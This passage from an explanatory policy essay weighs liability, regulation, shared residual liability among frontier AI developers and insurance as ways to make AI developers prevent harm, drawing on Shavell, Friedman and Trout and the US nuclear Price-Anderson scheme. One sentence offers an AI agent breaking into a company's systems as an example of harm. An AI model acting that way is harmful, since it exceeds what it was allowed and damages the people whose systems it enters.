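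Lieu wants his bill passed before this Congress ends. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, has also called for a power to halt models that pose catastrophic risks, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support for kill switches in both parties but calls the timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

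### Lawsuits and insurance as a backstop

A government could also leave more of the work to the courts. If developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have a reason to prevent it, and nobody would need to write detailed rules. The economist Steven Shavell set out the classic analysis in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He compares the two approaches on four points:

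- **Knowledge.** Companies usually know more than regulators about their own risks and what it would cost to reduce them. This favours liability.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts act only when somebody is harmed, while regulators have to check everyone. This also favours liability.
- **Ability to pay.** A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. This favours regulation.
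- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Victims may not sue if harm is spread thinly among them, appears years later or is hard to trace to one company. This favours regulation too.

AI developers know more than regulators, but liability has serious weaknesses for both small and catastrophic harms. Fraud is dispersed and hard to trace, and a lawsuit over a £500 scam would cost more than the loss. After a catastrophe, the victims might well identify the developer but find that it couldn't pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected payment is at most $50 million, so liability gives it a reason to spend only a twentieth of what the expected harm would justify on safety.

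Liability should work best between those extremes, where the victim is easy to identify and the developer can afford the damages. An AI agent breaking into a company's systems is a good example. Shavell concludes that society should generally use liability and regulation together, since neither is adequate alone.

Negligence law can also raise standards across an industry. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save. An AI developer likewise might not escape liability by showing that its competitors' safeguards were just as weak.

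Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a catastrophe costs more than the responsible company can pay, the other frontier developers cover the rest in proportion to how risky each of them is. He models this on American state funds that pay the customers of failed insurers.

Suppose developer A causes $200 billion in damage and can pay only $50 billion. If developers B, C, D and E account for 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the remaining risk, they cover the $150 billion shortfall by paying $60 billion, $45 billion, $30 billion and $15 billion. Victims receive more than A could pay alone, and the prospect of owing $60 billion gives B a reason to care about A's safety. Friedman expects developers to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common practices, which Congress could exempt from antitrust law. Developers could do this faster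 than regulators can write rules.

A might take more risks if its rivals will pay for part of the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals would pay only after A had exhausted its own money. He adds that victims already bear any damage A can't pay for, and they have no influence over A, whereas its competitors would have some.

The harder problem is deciding how risky each developer is. Friedman suggests a formula based on computing power, model size and revenue, but these mostly measure company size. A large, careful developer might owe more than a small, reckless one, and it could reduce its share by shrinking instead of by improving its safeguards. The total may also be more than all the developers together can pay. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Five developers worth $1 trillion each could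 together pay less than a third of that, even if they sold everything they owned. Friedman also acknowledges that the scheme applies only if a court first finds somebody liable.

American nuclear operators already share liability in a similar way. Each buys insurance for its own plant, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator contributes up to a fixed amount per reactor. Together these layers provide about $16 billion, and the Price-Anderson Act caps the industry's liability at roughly that level. As Kierans and colleagues note, a cap on liability doesn't limit the harm. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion.

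Insurers might also make developers safer by charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when this benefit outweighs the moral hazard that insurance creates. He finds insurance most promising for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers, because the market does little to punish carelessness about such accidents and executives tend to be overconfident. He recommends requiring the major developers to buy catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. He would not allow them to use an insurer owned by a single developer, since it would have little reason to be strict. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it did not fund the research.

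Trout sees much less promise in insurance for small risks and for accidents that harm a company's own customers, because customers can punish an unsafe product by leaving. That reasoning only partly applies to fraud, where the victims are often not the developer's customers. But insurance still deals poorly with fraud, because a liability insurer has a financial reason to prevent harm only when its client might lose in court. Hardly any scam victim could prove which developer's model the criminal used.

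A levy on fraud would make it easier to compensate these victims. The government could use the revenue to reimburse people who lost money to AI-enabled scams, and they would need to show only that they had been cheated, not whose model was used.
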